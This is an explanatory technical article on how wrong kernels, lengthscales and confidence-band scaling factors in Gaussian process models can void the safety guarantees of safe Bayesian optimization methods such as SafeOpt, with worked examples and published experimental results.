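# Wrong kernels and hyperparameters in Gaussian process safety models

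## How Gaussian process models decide what is safe to try

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Given a few noisy measurements of an unknown function, it predicts the function's value at every input, including untested ones, with a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty of each prediction. Bayesian optimization uses a GP to search for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to measure. Each measurement updates the GP, which then determines where to measure next. Safe Bayesian optimization deals with problems where some inputs are dangerous, such as flight controller settings that can crash the aircraft or nerve stimulator settings that can hurt the patient. The algorithm may therefore test an input only if the GP predicts with high confidence that the function's value there is above a safety threshold.

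Confidence that an input is safe comes from an uncertainty band, the prediction plus and minus some number of standard deviations. The band's width depends heavily on assumptions made before the first measurement, especially about how fast and how smoothly the function varies. If those assumptions are wrong, the band can be far too narrow, and the model can classify a dangerous input as safe.

### Gaussian process regression

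The standard textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, chapter "Regression") defines a GP as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Each random variable is the function's value at one input. A mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ completely specify the GP. The kernel is the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$ before any data are observed.

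Suppose there are $t$ measurements $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and Gaussian with variance $\sigma_n^2$. Conditioning the GP on them gives another GP, the posterior, with mean and variance

$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

The vector $y_t$ contains the measured values, the matrix $K_t$ contains the kernel values for every pair of tested inputs, the vector $k_t(x)$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and each tested input, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance $k(x,x)$ minus a term that represents the information the measurements provide about $x$.

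The measured values $y_t$ appear only in the first formula. With the kernel and noise variance fixed, the width of the band therefore depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. A very surprising measurement moves the mean, but it narrows the band only as much as an expected measurement at the same location would.

### Kernels and hyperparameters

The squared-exponential kernel depends only on the distance $r$ between two inputs:

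$$k_{\mathrm{SE}}(r) = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

It has two adjustable numbers, and the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ makes a third. The usual name for all three is hyperparameters.

The lengthscale $\ell$ is roughly how far one must move before the function can change appreciably. In one dimension, a random function from this GP crosses zero upward about once every $2\pi\ell$ units. The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function typically strays from its mean, and therefore how wide the band is where there are no data. The noise variance sets how much of the scatter in the measurements the model attributes to measurement error. If it is large, each measurement narrows the band only a little.

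The posterior standard deviation can depend strongly on the lengthscale, even when the data stay the same. With one measurement, $\sigma_f = 1$ and $\sigma_n = 0.1$, the variance formula gives a posterior standard deviation one unit away of 1.00 for $\ell = 0.3$, 0.80 for $\ell = 1$, and 0.34 for $\ell = 3$. At $\ell = 0.3$, the measurement barely reduces the uncertainty there.

The squared-exponential kernel assumes a function with derivatives of every order. The statistician Michael Stein argued that this is unrealistic for many physical processes and recommended the Matérn family, as Rasmussen and Williams report. Its general form is

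$$k_{\nu}(r) = \frac{\sigma_f^2\, z^{\nu} B_\nu(z)}{2^{\nu-1}\,\Gamma(\nu)}, \qquad z = \frac{r\sqrt{2\nu}}{\ell},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $B_\nu$ a modified Bessel function. The parameter $\nu$ controls smoothness: the process has $m$ derivatives, in the mean-square sense, exactly when $\nu > m$. At $\nu = 1/2$ the functions are continuous but very jagged, and as $\nu$ grows without limit the kernel turns into the squared exponential. Two intermediate cases have simple formulas and are popular in practice:

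$$k_{3/2}(r) = \sigma_f^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{3}\,r}{\ell}\right)e^{-\sqrt{3}\,r/\ell},$$

$$k_{5/2}(r) = \sigma_f^2\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{5}\,r}{\ell} + \frac{5r^2}{3\ell^2}\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r/\ell}.$$

Rasmussen and Williams add that one probably cannot use finite, noisy data to distinguish between values of $\nu$ of about 7/2 or more, or to distinguish any of them from the squared exponential. Choosing between them then requires prior knowledge.

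### The safe optimization problem

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) posed the problem in the form much later work has adopted. An unknown function $f$ assigns a reward to every input in a finite set $D$. In each round $t$, the algorithm picks an input $x_t$ and receives a noisy measurement of $f(x_t)$. It should find an input with a high reward, and every input it tests must satisfy $f(x_t) \ge h$, where $h$ is a safety threshold the user sets in advance.

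Controller tuning is a typical case. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the control laws of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. An input is one setting of the controller's parameters, and a measurement is one flight with that setting. They modelled safety separately from performance because a controller with high gains may follow the desired path closely on average and still overshoot and exceed its limits. A safety function might return, for example, the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight.

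Researchers distinguish safe Bayesian optimization, which must satisfy the constraints in every iteration, from constrained Bayesian optimization, which may violate them during the search as long as the final answer satisfies them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

### SafeOpt step by step

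SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues proposed, starts from a safe seed $S_0$, a set of one or more inputs that the user already knows to be safe. Without a seed, the first test might be unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics, a simulation or domain knowledge can often supply a setting that performs poorly but is safe.

In each round SafeOpt computes the band

$$\left[\mu_{t-1}(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),\;\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\right]$$

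for every input. The scaling factor $\beta_t$ is the number of posterior standard deviations on each side of the mean, and the safety theorem depends on choosing it large enough. SafeOpt then intersects the new band with all earlier ones, so that the lower bound $\underline{f}_t(x)$ can only rise and the upper bound $\overline{f}_t(x)$ can only fall. This is convenient for the proofs, since a certified input never loses its certificate. It also means that a lower bound which has once climbed above the true function stays there.

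The safe set grows outward from inputs that already belong to it. SafeOpt assumes a known Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how fast the function can change per unit of distance $d$, and computes

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \left\{x' \in D : \underline{f}_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\right\}.$$

Suppose the threshold is 0, $L$ is 3, and a safe input has posterior mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2. With $\beta = 2$, the lower bound is 0.6, and every input within a distance of 0.2 joins the safe set. If a wrong lengthscale shrank the standard deviation to 0.05 on the same data, the lower bound would be 0.9 and the distance would grow to 0.3.

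SafeOpt does not test safe inputs indiscriminately. It looks for potential expanders, the safe inputs where a favourable measurement could certify something new:

$$G_t = \left\{x \in S_t : \text{some } x' \notin S_t \text{ satisfies } \overline{f}_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h\right\}.$$

It also looks for potential maximizers, the safe inputs that could still turn out to be the best:

$$M_t = \left\{x \in S_t : \overline{f}_t(x) \ge \max_{x' \in S_t} \underline{f}_t(x')\right\}.$$

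It picks the input with the widest band from the union of $G_t$ and $M_t$, measures the function there, updates the GP and begins the next round.

Many implementations drop the Lipschitz constant and certify an input as soon as its own lower bound reaches the threshold, so safety depends entirely on the confidence band. Sui and colleagues described this variant, and it became especially popular in robotics. Recent work keeps the same structure. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) defines the safe set as the inputs whose lower bounds exceed the thresholds, and its safety guarantee relies only on sampling inside that set.

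If SafeOpt's assumptions hold, a theorem guarantees, with a probability that the user chooses, that every test is safe and that after a finite number of tests the algorithm identifies an input whose reward is within a small margin of the best reachable one. The best reachable input may not be the best overall, because no safe algorithm of this kind can get to a higher peak that lies beyond a region of unsafe inputs.

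Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt on 100 random functions drawn from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel, using 100 different seeds for each function. SafeOpt very rarely sampled below the safety threshold, whereas GP-UCB, a standard optimizer with no safety rule, did so regularly. They designed the test to match the model's assumptions exactly, so it doesn't show what happens when the kernel is wrong. In their medical example, which used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, they fitted the kernel to data from 351 stimulations. Someone planning the first safe experiment on a new system may have no such data.

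### Safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions change its state, uses GP bands in two ways. The first is to model which states are safe. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) considers an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. The agent may visit a state only if the state's lower bound is above the safety threshold and the agent can get there and back through states whose lower bounds are also above it. Without the return condition, a rover could enter a crater where it is in no immediate danger but has no safe way out.

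The other use is to predict how a system with unknown dynamics will move. Control engineers call a system safe if the controller stabilizes it under every model within a stated range of uncertainty, or if the system never leaves a safe region of its state space. A GP band can serve as that range. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that such methods need the uncertainty to be specified in advance, and accurately enough to guarantee stability. If the band is too narrow, the true dynamics would fall outside the range for which the engineer has checked the controller.

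### Three ways for the model to be wrong

The kernel family may be wrong. The squared exponential kernel, for example, assumes that the function is infinitely smooth. If the true function has a kink, that assumption is false for every lengthscale.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains that wrong hyperparameters can void a safety guarantee even when the kernel family is right. The theory requires the true function to belong to the space of functions that the kernel generates. With squared-exponential kernels, a function can belong to that space for one lengthscale but not for another.

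The noise model may also be wrong. The usual choice is Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere, which Stenger and colleagues recommend as a starting point because it has only one number to estimate. They also warn that the noise may vary with the controller's parameters, and that outliers badly degrade predictions under a Gaussian noise model. The confidence bounds behind SafeOpt have a similar restriction. According to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), the standard bounds are derived for noise of constant size with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

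These errors can hide one another. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a lengthscale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then imposed a wrong lengthscale and fitted the other hyperparameters to the data. With a lengthscale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89 because the model could only fit the function's real variation as measurement error. With a lengthscale of 0.3, it fell to 0.00005 because the fitted function could pass through nearly every point. An engineer who saw only the fitted noise could easily blame the sensor in the first case and trust it too much in the second.

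### Why an error costs more here

In ordinary Bayesian optimization, a poor model wastes experiments. The search may stay too long in the wrong region or settle on a mediocre answer, but a disappointing measurement is just more data. Many users re-estimate the hyperparameters as they go, and Stenger and colleagues report that this works well in many applications.

Safe optimization can't rely on mistakes to reveal that a confidence band is too narrow. The band alone determines which tests are allowed, so the most direct way to discover the error is to run an unsafe test. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the setting allows no tuning phase for the scaling factor or anything else that safety depends on. Even the measurements used to estimate a Lipschitz constant must already be safe. The selection rule adds to the risk because it favors the most uncertain candidates. Berkenkamp and colleagues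 observe that, early in a run, these typically lie on the boundary of the safe set, so the algorithm tends to run its first tests where the margin for error is smallest.

A bound violation occurs when the true function leaves the band at any input, and a safety violation occurs when the algorithm tests an unsafe input. A bound violation does not always cause a safety violation. For example, the function may rise above the upper bound, or fall below the lower bound but stay well above the threshold. In the variant of SafeOpt that relies only on the band, an unsafe test outside the seed always involves a bound violation, because the algorithm chose an input whose lower bound was above the threshold but whose true value was below it.

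Fiedler and colleagues measured how often the bounds fail and how often SafeOpt tests an unsafe input when the scaling factor is set by a common rule of thumb, $\beta = 2$. They built 100 test functions from a squared-exponential kernel, simulated 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and gave the GP the correct kernel and lengthscale. On average, the bounds were violated in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the bounds failed far more often for some functions than for others. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function of the same kind, with a safety threshold only slightly below the function's average value, and 2,862 runs tested at least one unsafe input. Although the two rates are close, a more lenient threshold could have lowered the second without changing the first. Because the kernel and lengthscale were correct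 in both experiments, the failures came from the scaling factor.

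## What an uncertainty band promises, and on what assumptions

Many users set the scaling factor to 2 because a Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. That 95% applies to a single input, and only on average over functions drawn from the model. SafeOpt needs a guarantee that holds for the one function it is testing, at every input and in every round. Theorems provide scaling factors that achieve this, but to use them, the user must know properties of the function that are hard to determine.

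### Credible sets and confidence sets

A GP posterior directly provides credible sets. A credible set contains the function with a stated probability under the model's posterior, conditional on the observed data, with the function treated as random. A confidence set instead contains a fixed true function with a stated probability over repeated draws of the noisy measurements.

Suppose the model's prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at some input, and nobody has measured anything nearby. The interval from −2 to 2 is then a 95% credible set. If the true value is 1, the interval contains it every time the experiment is repeated, but if the true value is 3, it never does. The 95% success rate is an average over functions drawn from the prior, so it doesn't help an engineer whose machine has the value 3.

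*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) explains why safe control calls for confidence sets. If a set contains the true system with probability 99%, a controller that works for every model in the set will work on the true system with at least that probability. The set must not be too large, or there may be no controller that works for every model in it.

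### From one input to a whole run

A pointwise bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ at each input separately, and a uniform bound holds with that probability at all inputs at once. If a bound held 95.4% of the time at each of 20 inputs, with independent errors, it would hold at all 20 only 39% of the time. In a GP model the errors at neighbouring inputs are correlated, so the probability falls by less than this. But SafeOpt searches the whole input set for candidates, and one lower bound that is too high can be enough to cause an unsafe test.

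A time-uniform bound also holds after every measurement. SafeOpt needs this because it intersects each band with all the earlier ones, so an error in one round stays for good. Fiedler and colleagues write the full requirement as

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\,|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) \;\text{ for all } x \in D \text{ and } t \ge 1\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability concerns only the data and $f$ is fixed.

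SafeOpt also chooses each input in response to earlier measurements, including their noise, so a proof that treats the inputs as fixed in advance doesn't cover it. In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues proved a simpler bound for fixed inputs and independent noise, which is useful for a data set collected beforehand but not for SafeOpt.

### The function space behind a kernel

No finite set of measurements can limit what an arbitrary function does between the tested inputs. The theorems therefore make assumptions about the function, and most state them in terms of the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates.

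Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, build the space from the kernel itself. If one argument of the kernel is held at a point $x_i$, then $k(\cdot, x_i)$ is a function of the other argument. For the squared-exponential kernel it is a bell-shaped bump centred at $x_i$. The RKHS contains every weighted sum of such functions, $f = \sum_i c_i\,k(\cdot, x_i)$, together with the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a finite sum is given by

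$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_i \sum_j c_i c_j\, k(x_i, x_j).$$

The norm measures both size and roughness. Every function in the space satisfies $|f(x)| \le \|f\|_k \sqrt{k(x,x)}$, so with a signal variance of 1, a function that reaches a value of 10 has a norm of at least 10. To see the effect of roughness, consider a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 and signal variance 1. The smallest possible norm of a function that equals 1 at one input and −1 at another is $\sqrt{2/(1-k(r))}$, where $r$ is the distance between the inputs. This minimum rises from 1.4 at a distance of 3 to 2.3 at 1, 6.7 at 0.3, and 20 at 0.1.

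Some functions have no finite norm, and the kernel determines which ones. For a Matérn kernel in $d$ dimensions, the RKHS is a Sobolev space of order $\nu + d/2$ when that number is an integer. Roughly, it contains the functions whose derivatives up to that order have finite average squared size. The RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel is much smaller and contains only infinitely differentiable functions.

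### Why a GP's own samples fall outside

If the RKHS of a GP's kernel is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels on an interval, a function drawn from the GP lies in that space with probability zero.

On a bounded region, a continuous kernel has a sequence of basis functions $e_1, e_2, \dots$, which in many common cases run from smooth to wiggly. Every function in the RKHS has the form $f = \sum_i a_i e_i$ with a finite squared norm $\sum_i a_i^2$. A GP sample has the same form, but its coefficients $a_i$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, so the expected squared norm of the first $m$ terms is $m$, which grows without limit. This suggests that samples fall outside the RKHS, but Kanagawa and colleagues caution that the argument is only a heuristic, because the series for the sample converges more weakly than in the RKHS norm. The proof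 uses Driscoll's theorem, under which a GP sample belongs to a given RKHS with a probability of either zero or one, and the probability is zero for the kernel's own RKHS.

Samples are only somewhat rougher than the functions in the RKHS. With a Matérn kernel, a sample's smoothness is about $\nu$, while functions in the RKHS have smoothness $\nu + d/2$. An earlier review, *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), gives the example of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process (Matérn with $\nu = 1/2$), whose samples are rougher than the functions in its RKHS, a first-order Sobolev space. With a squared-exponential kernel, samples are infinitely differentiable and lie just outside the RKHS. Under suitable conditions a slightly larger RKHS contains the samples, so Kanagawa and colleagues see no contradiction between the two ways of modelling.

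The difference matters for safety because the theorems require a number $B$ with $\|f\|_k \le B$. Someone who believes the true function is a GP sample on an interval cannot name a finite $B$. On a finite grid, such as the one SafeOpt searches, every function has a finite norm if the kernel is positive definite. But the expected squared norm of a sample equals the number of grid points, so the norm is about 10 on a grid of 100 points and about 100 on a grid of 10,000. A value of $B$ chosen for the coarse grid is therefore too small for the fine one.

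### How large the scaling factor must be

The most widely used theorem comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*. They treat the GP prior as an aid to designing the algorithm, not as a belief about the function, which they assume is a fixed member of the RKHS with $\|f\|_k \le B$. The noise must be $R$-sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. Noise that always lies between $-R$ and $R$ also qualifies. With a kernel scaled so that $k(x,x) \le 1$, the time-uniform bound then holds for

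$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_t + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the maximum information gain, which is the largest possible mutual information between the function and any $t$ noisy measurements of it. It grows slowly with $t$ for the squared-exponential kernel and faster for Matérn kernels, especially when the input has many dimensions.

The two terms of $\beta_t$ account for two sources of error. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, so its error is what it would be with exact measurements, plus the weighted sum of the noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that the first error is at most $\|f\|_k\,\sigma_t(x)$. Kanagawa and colleagues give a related interpretation for exact measurements, in which the posterior standard deviation is the largest error the model can make on any function of norm 1. A function of norm 10 can therefore be up to 10 posterior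 standard deviations from the prediction even without noise. The second term of $\beta_t$ covers the noise, using an inequality that holds at all times simultaneously, even when the algorithm picks inputs in response to past noise.

This bound is much tighter than the one the original SafeOpt theorem took from Srinivas and colleagues (2010), which used $\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)}$. With $B = 10$, $\gamma_t = 5$, $t = 20$, $\delta = 0.01$ and noise between −1 and 1, the older formula gives a band of about 812 standard deviations on each side, which would hardly ever certify anything, while the newer one gives 14.6.

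Even the newer formula is awkward to use because $\gamma_t$ is hard to compute, and the published growth rates leave out the constants. But a safe algorithm only needs the band after it has seen the data, so it can replace the most informative possible measurements with the ones it actually made. Fiedler and colleagues trace the best version of this idea to the doctoral thesis of Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

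$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $K_t$ is the kernel matrix from the posterior formulas, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the GP uses. Published versions of the formula have contained errors. In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues left out a square root on the determinant in one equation, which doubles the term $\ln\det$, but their next equation is correct. In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues printed a similar formula with $R$ in place of $R/\sqrt{\lambda}$. These factors are equal only when $\lambda = 1$, and at $\lambda = 0.01$ they differ by a factor of ten.

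The determinant measures how much information the measurements provide about the function. With $B = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$, $R = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and a signal variance of 1, $\beta$ is 13.0 before any measurement. It rises to 14.1 after 20 measurements at the same input, or to 20.1 after 20 measurements at inputs too far apart to be correlated. The norm bound $B$ contributes 10 in every case.

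### Noise with heavier tails

The assumption of sub-Gaussian noise excludes sensors that occasionally produce extreme readings. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds for several wider classes, including sub-exponential noise, which can have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and noise for which the user knows only an upper limit on the variance.

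Teutsch and colleagues treat the two sources of error separately. In the older bounds, the allowance for noise is proportional to $\sigma_t(x)$, so it is largest far from the data, even though the measurements have almost no weight in the prediction there and their noise barely affects it. Teutsch and colleagues instead make the allowance depend on the size of the measurements' weights in the prediction at $x$. They first prove the bound on a grid, then add a small term to extend it to the inputs in between. To make the bound hold in every round, they divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among the rounds, giving later rounds smaller and smaller shares.

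The band is wider when less is known about the noise. For a grid of 100 points, a single round and $\delta = 0.01$, their formulas multiply the noise's standard deviation by 4.6 if the noise is sub-Gaussian and by 141 if only its variance is known. The second factor grows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so requiring a very small failure probability makes the band much wider. These bounds still assume a known kernel and a known $B$.

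### Whether a user can know all this

The noise level $R$ is the easiest quantity in the formula to justify. Fiedler and colleagues regard the sub-Gaussian assumption as harmless in many cases, and $R$ has a clear physical meaning. An engineer can repeat a measurement at a known safe input and look at the scatter, although a modest number of repeats won't reveal rare outliers, and the noise may be larger elsewhere. The GP's noise variance $\lambda$ doesn't have to match the real noise because, as Fiedler and colleagues pointed out in 2021, the theorem treats the two as separate quantities. If $\lambda$ is too small, the posterior standard deviation shrinks, but the factor $R/\sqrt{\lambda}$ grows to compensate, a correction that is lost if the user sets $\beta = 2$.

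Whether the function belongs to the RKHS is harder to judge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) calls the assumption of membership harmless in most cases, possibly because many kernels have an RKHS that contains a close approximation to any continuous function on a bounded region. In their longer 2024 paper, Fiedler and colleagues were more cautious, because the theorem needs exact membership and a wrong lengthscale alone can rule it out. Close approximations don't solve this problem by themselves, because if the function lies outside the RKHS, their norms grow without bound as they approach it, and no fixed $B$ covers them all.

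The kernel must also be fixed before the data arrive. Fiedler and colleagues noted in 2021 that their theorem does not directly apply when the user estimates the lengthscale from the data, whether by maximizing a likelihood or by putting a prior on it. Many safe optimization studies keep the hyperparameters fixed, according to Stenger and colleagues, but a fixed kernel can still be wrong. They add that it is often unclear how to choose the values for a truly unknown function, and they cite a 2019 study that reported safety violations caused by wrong hyperparameters.

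The strongest objection concerns $B$. In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues hoped that domain knowledge could supply a bound on the norm, but left the method to future work. Three years later they reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that could supply one. Some descriptions express the norm through the function's values at finitely many points, but numerical methods based on them give only lower bounds and need exact values, while the user has noisy ones. Others describe the norm as a kind of energy that penalizes high frequencies. This helps intuition, but an engineer who knows the stiffness of a spring or the top speed of a motor cannot turn that knowledge into a value for $B$. The 2025 paper concludes that typical engineering knowledge cannot currently provide an upper bound.

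Data alone can't give an upper bound on a function's norm. If a function equals 1 at one input and −1 at another, those two values prove that the norm is at least some number. More values can only raise that number, and they never rule out a sharp wiggle between the tested inputs. Researchers have therefore estimated the norm under extra assumptions, or based safety on a limit on the function's slope instead.

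### What happens when the scaling factor is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues used a correct kernel with a scaling factor of $\beta = 2$, and the band failed in about 27% of the data sets. The theorem would have required a scaling factor above 10, because all 100 test functions had a norm of 10. The standard deviation of the failure rate across functions was 87% of the maximum possible for that average, so for most functions the band must have failed either almost never or almost always.

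The design of the experiment probably explains this. The measurements came from the interval between 0 and 1, but the experiment checked the band from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the prediction returns to 0 and the band extends about 2 on each side, regardless of the noise. A function that exceeds 2 there falls outside the band in every data set. The experiment therefore tests extrapolation more than prediction near the data, so the average is less representative of ordinary regression. It is still relevant to SafeOpt, which must assess inputs at the edge of its data.

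They also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10, with 20 rounds per run. They tested $\beta = 2$ as well as the determinant formula with $\delta = 0.01$ and different values of $B$. The 2,862 unsafe runs for $\beta = 2$ were on the worst of these functions.

| Setting | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
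|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| $B = 2.5$ (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| $B = 20$ (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the function's value at the input the algorithm recommends at the end, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

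The guarantee allows at most 1% of runs to be unsafe on each function separately, so a low average across functions doesn't show that it held. With $B = 2.5$, the average rate was below 1%, but on the worst function 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe.

With the correct norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, although the theorem allowed up to 1%. But 30% of the runs never started, because the band was too wide to certify anything useful. Doubling $B$ raised that share to 68%. So a user who doesn't know the norm can't choose a very large value to be safe, and Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody can say what "very large" would mean for a given machine.

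The unsafe runs for $\beta = 2$ might have been more frequent in many real implementations, because this version of SafeOpt also used a Lipschitz constant computed from the true function. That constant protects against some errors in the band, and the variant popular in robotics lacks this protection.

### The case for a constant

Most practitioners still use a constant $\beta$. Stenger and colleagues, who reviewed 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimization in control and robotics, report that 2 and 3 are the usual choices in safe optimization. They accept that such constants often invalidate the guarantee but argue that they can still produce usefully cautious behaviour, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge the successes reported on real robots. The table gives this some support. With $\beta = 2$, about 96% of the runs were safe and nearly all of them started. If a failed run only means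 a restart, a constant may be preferable to an algorithm that fails to start in 30% of cases.

Fiedler and colleagues reply that SafeOpt was meant to solve a different problem. Finding the constant by trial and error would be a tuning phase, which the setting rules out, and if the constant comes from experience with other machines, nothing shows that it suits the new one. For robots that can survive a few crashes, they recommend methods designed to learn from crashes. The table also contains some evidence against the constant. Even with a norm bound four times too small, the determinant formula had an average rate of unsafe runs of 0.859%, compared with 3.95% for the constant, and the same final performance.

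The kernel may also partly explain reported successes with $\beta = 2$. According to Stenger and colleagues, the most common choice in safe optimization is a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3/2$ and short lengthscales. A short lengthscale keeps the posterior standard deviation large away from the data, so a margin of two standard deviations can still be wide. An engineer who copies $\beta = 2$ but uses a longer lengthscale gets a narrower band, which may be too narrow to be safe.

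## Lengthscales that are too long or too short

The lengthscale determines how far from a measurement the model still uses it as evidence. If the lengthscale is too long, the model certifies inputs as safe from one good reading that has almost nothing to do with their values. If it is too short, the model learns little from a reading even about nearby inputs, and the algorithm may never move beyond the safe inputs it started with. An overlong lengthscale can therefore damage the machine, while an overly short one mostly wastes experiments. The theory of function spaces shows the same asymmetry, since shortening the lengthscale weakens the confidence bounds by an amount the user can calculate, but lengthening it can invalidate them.

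### One reading, several lengthscales

Suppose an engineer measures a function at $x = 0$, without noise, and reads exactly 1. The safety threshold is 0, the signal variance is 1, the scaling factor is $\beta = 2$, and the kernel is the squared exponential, $k(x) = \exp(-x^2/2\ell^2)$. The posterior formulas then reduce to

$$\mu(x) = k(x), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - k(x)^2.$$

In the variant of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant, an input is certified if $k(x) - 2\sqrt{1 - k(x)^2} \ge 0$, which means $k(x)^2 \ge 4/5$. Since $k(x)^2 = \exp(-x^2/\ell^2)$, this gives

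$$|x| \le \ell\sqrt{\ln(5/4)} \approx 0.47\,\ell.$$

The certified distance is proportional to the lengthscale, and the single reading can't correct a wrong lengthscale. A reading of 1 is equally probable under every lengthscale, because it contains no information about how fast the function varies.

At the edge of the certified region, the posterior mean is 0.89 and the standard deviation is 0.45. The threshold is two standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of a value below it under the model is 2.3%, whatever the lengthscale.

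Suppose the function comes from a GP with lengthscale 1, but the engineer's model uses 4. The model certifies every input up to $x \approx 1.89$ as safe. With the correct lengthscale, the correlation between the values at 0 and 1.89 is 0.17, so the mean at 1.89 is 0.17 and the standard deviation is 0.99. The probability that this input is unsafe is about 43%.

The same calculation for other lengthscales, with the true one fixed at 1, gives these results:

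| Lengthscale in the model | Certified distance | True probability that the edge is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.12 | below $10^{-15}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.0015% |
| 1 (correct) | 0.47 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.89 | 43% |

A lengthscale that is 50% too long makes the edge almost five times as likely to be unsafe as the model implies. As the lengthscale grows further, that probability approaches 50%, because the edge is so far from the measurement that the reading gives no information about it.

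The band is widest at the two edges, on either side of the measurement, so SafeOpt would test one of them next. With a model lengthscale of 4, the actual probability that at least one edge is unsafe is about 68%, while the probability under the model is less than 5%.

More readings don't necessarily help. If the engineer has noise-free readings of 1 at $x = 0$ and $x = 7$, the model with lengthscale 4 certifies every input between them as safe. It gives a 1% probability of an unsafe value at the midpoint. With the correct lengthscale of 1, the readings provide practically no information about the midpoint, and that probability is almost exactly 50%.

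### When exploration stops

A short lengthscale produces a small safe set. Suppose SafeOpt searches a grid with a spacing of 0.2. With a lengthscale of 1, the reading at 0 certifies two grid points on each side. With a lengthscale of 0.25, it certifies inputs only up to a distance of 0.12, so the safe set contains only the seed. If there is no noise, measuring the seed again adds no information, and the search cannot continue. In this example, the same happens for every lengthscale below 0.42.

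For a reading $y$ above a threshold of 0 and a general scaling factor, the certified distance is

$$\ell\sqrt{\ln\left(1 + y^2/\beta^2\right)}.$$

A reading of 0.25 with $\beta = 2$ certifies a distance of only $0.12\,\ell$, so the steps get smaller as the search nears the threshold. A larger scaling factor $\beta$ also shortens them. With a norm bound of 10, the theorem requires $\beta = 10$ even without noise, and a reading of 1 then certifies only $0.10\,\ell$. To cover the same distance as the same reading with $\beta = 2$, the lengthscale would have to be almost five times as long. A longer lengthscale is therefore tempting when a carefully computed band is too wide for the search to start, but it gives up the safety that the larger scaling factor was supposed to provide.

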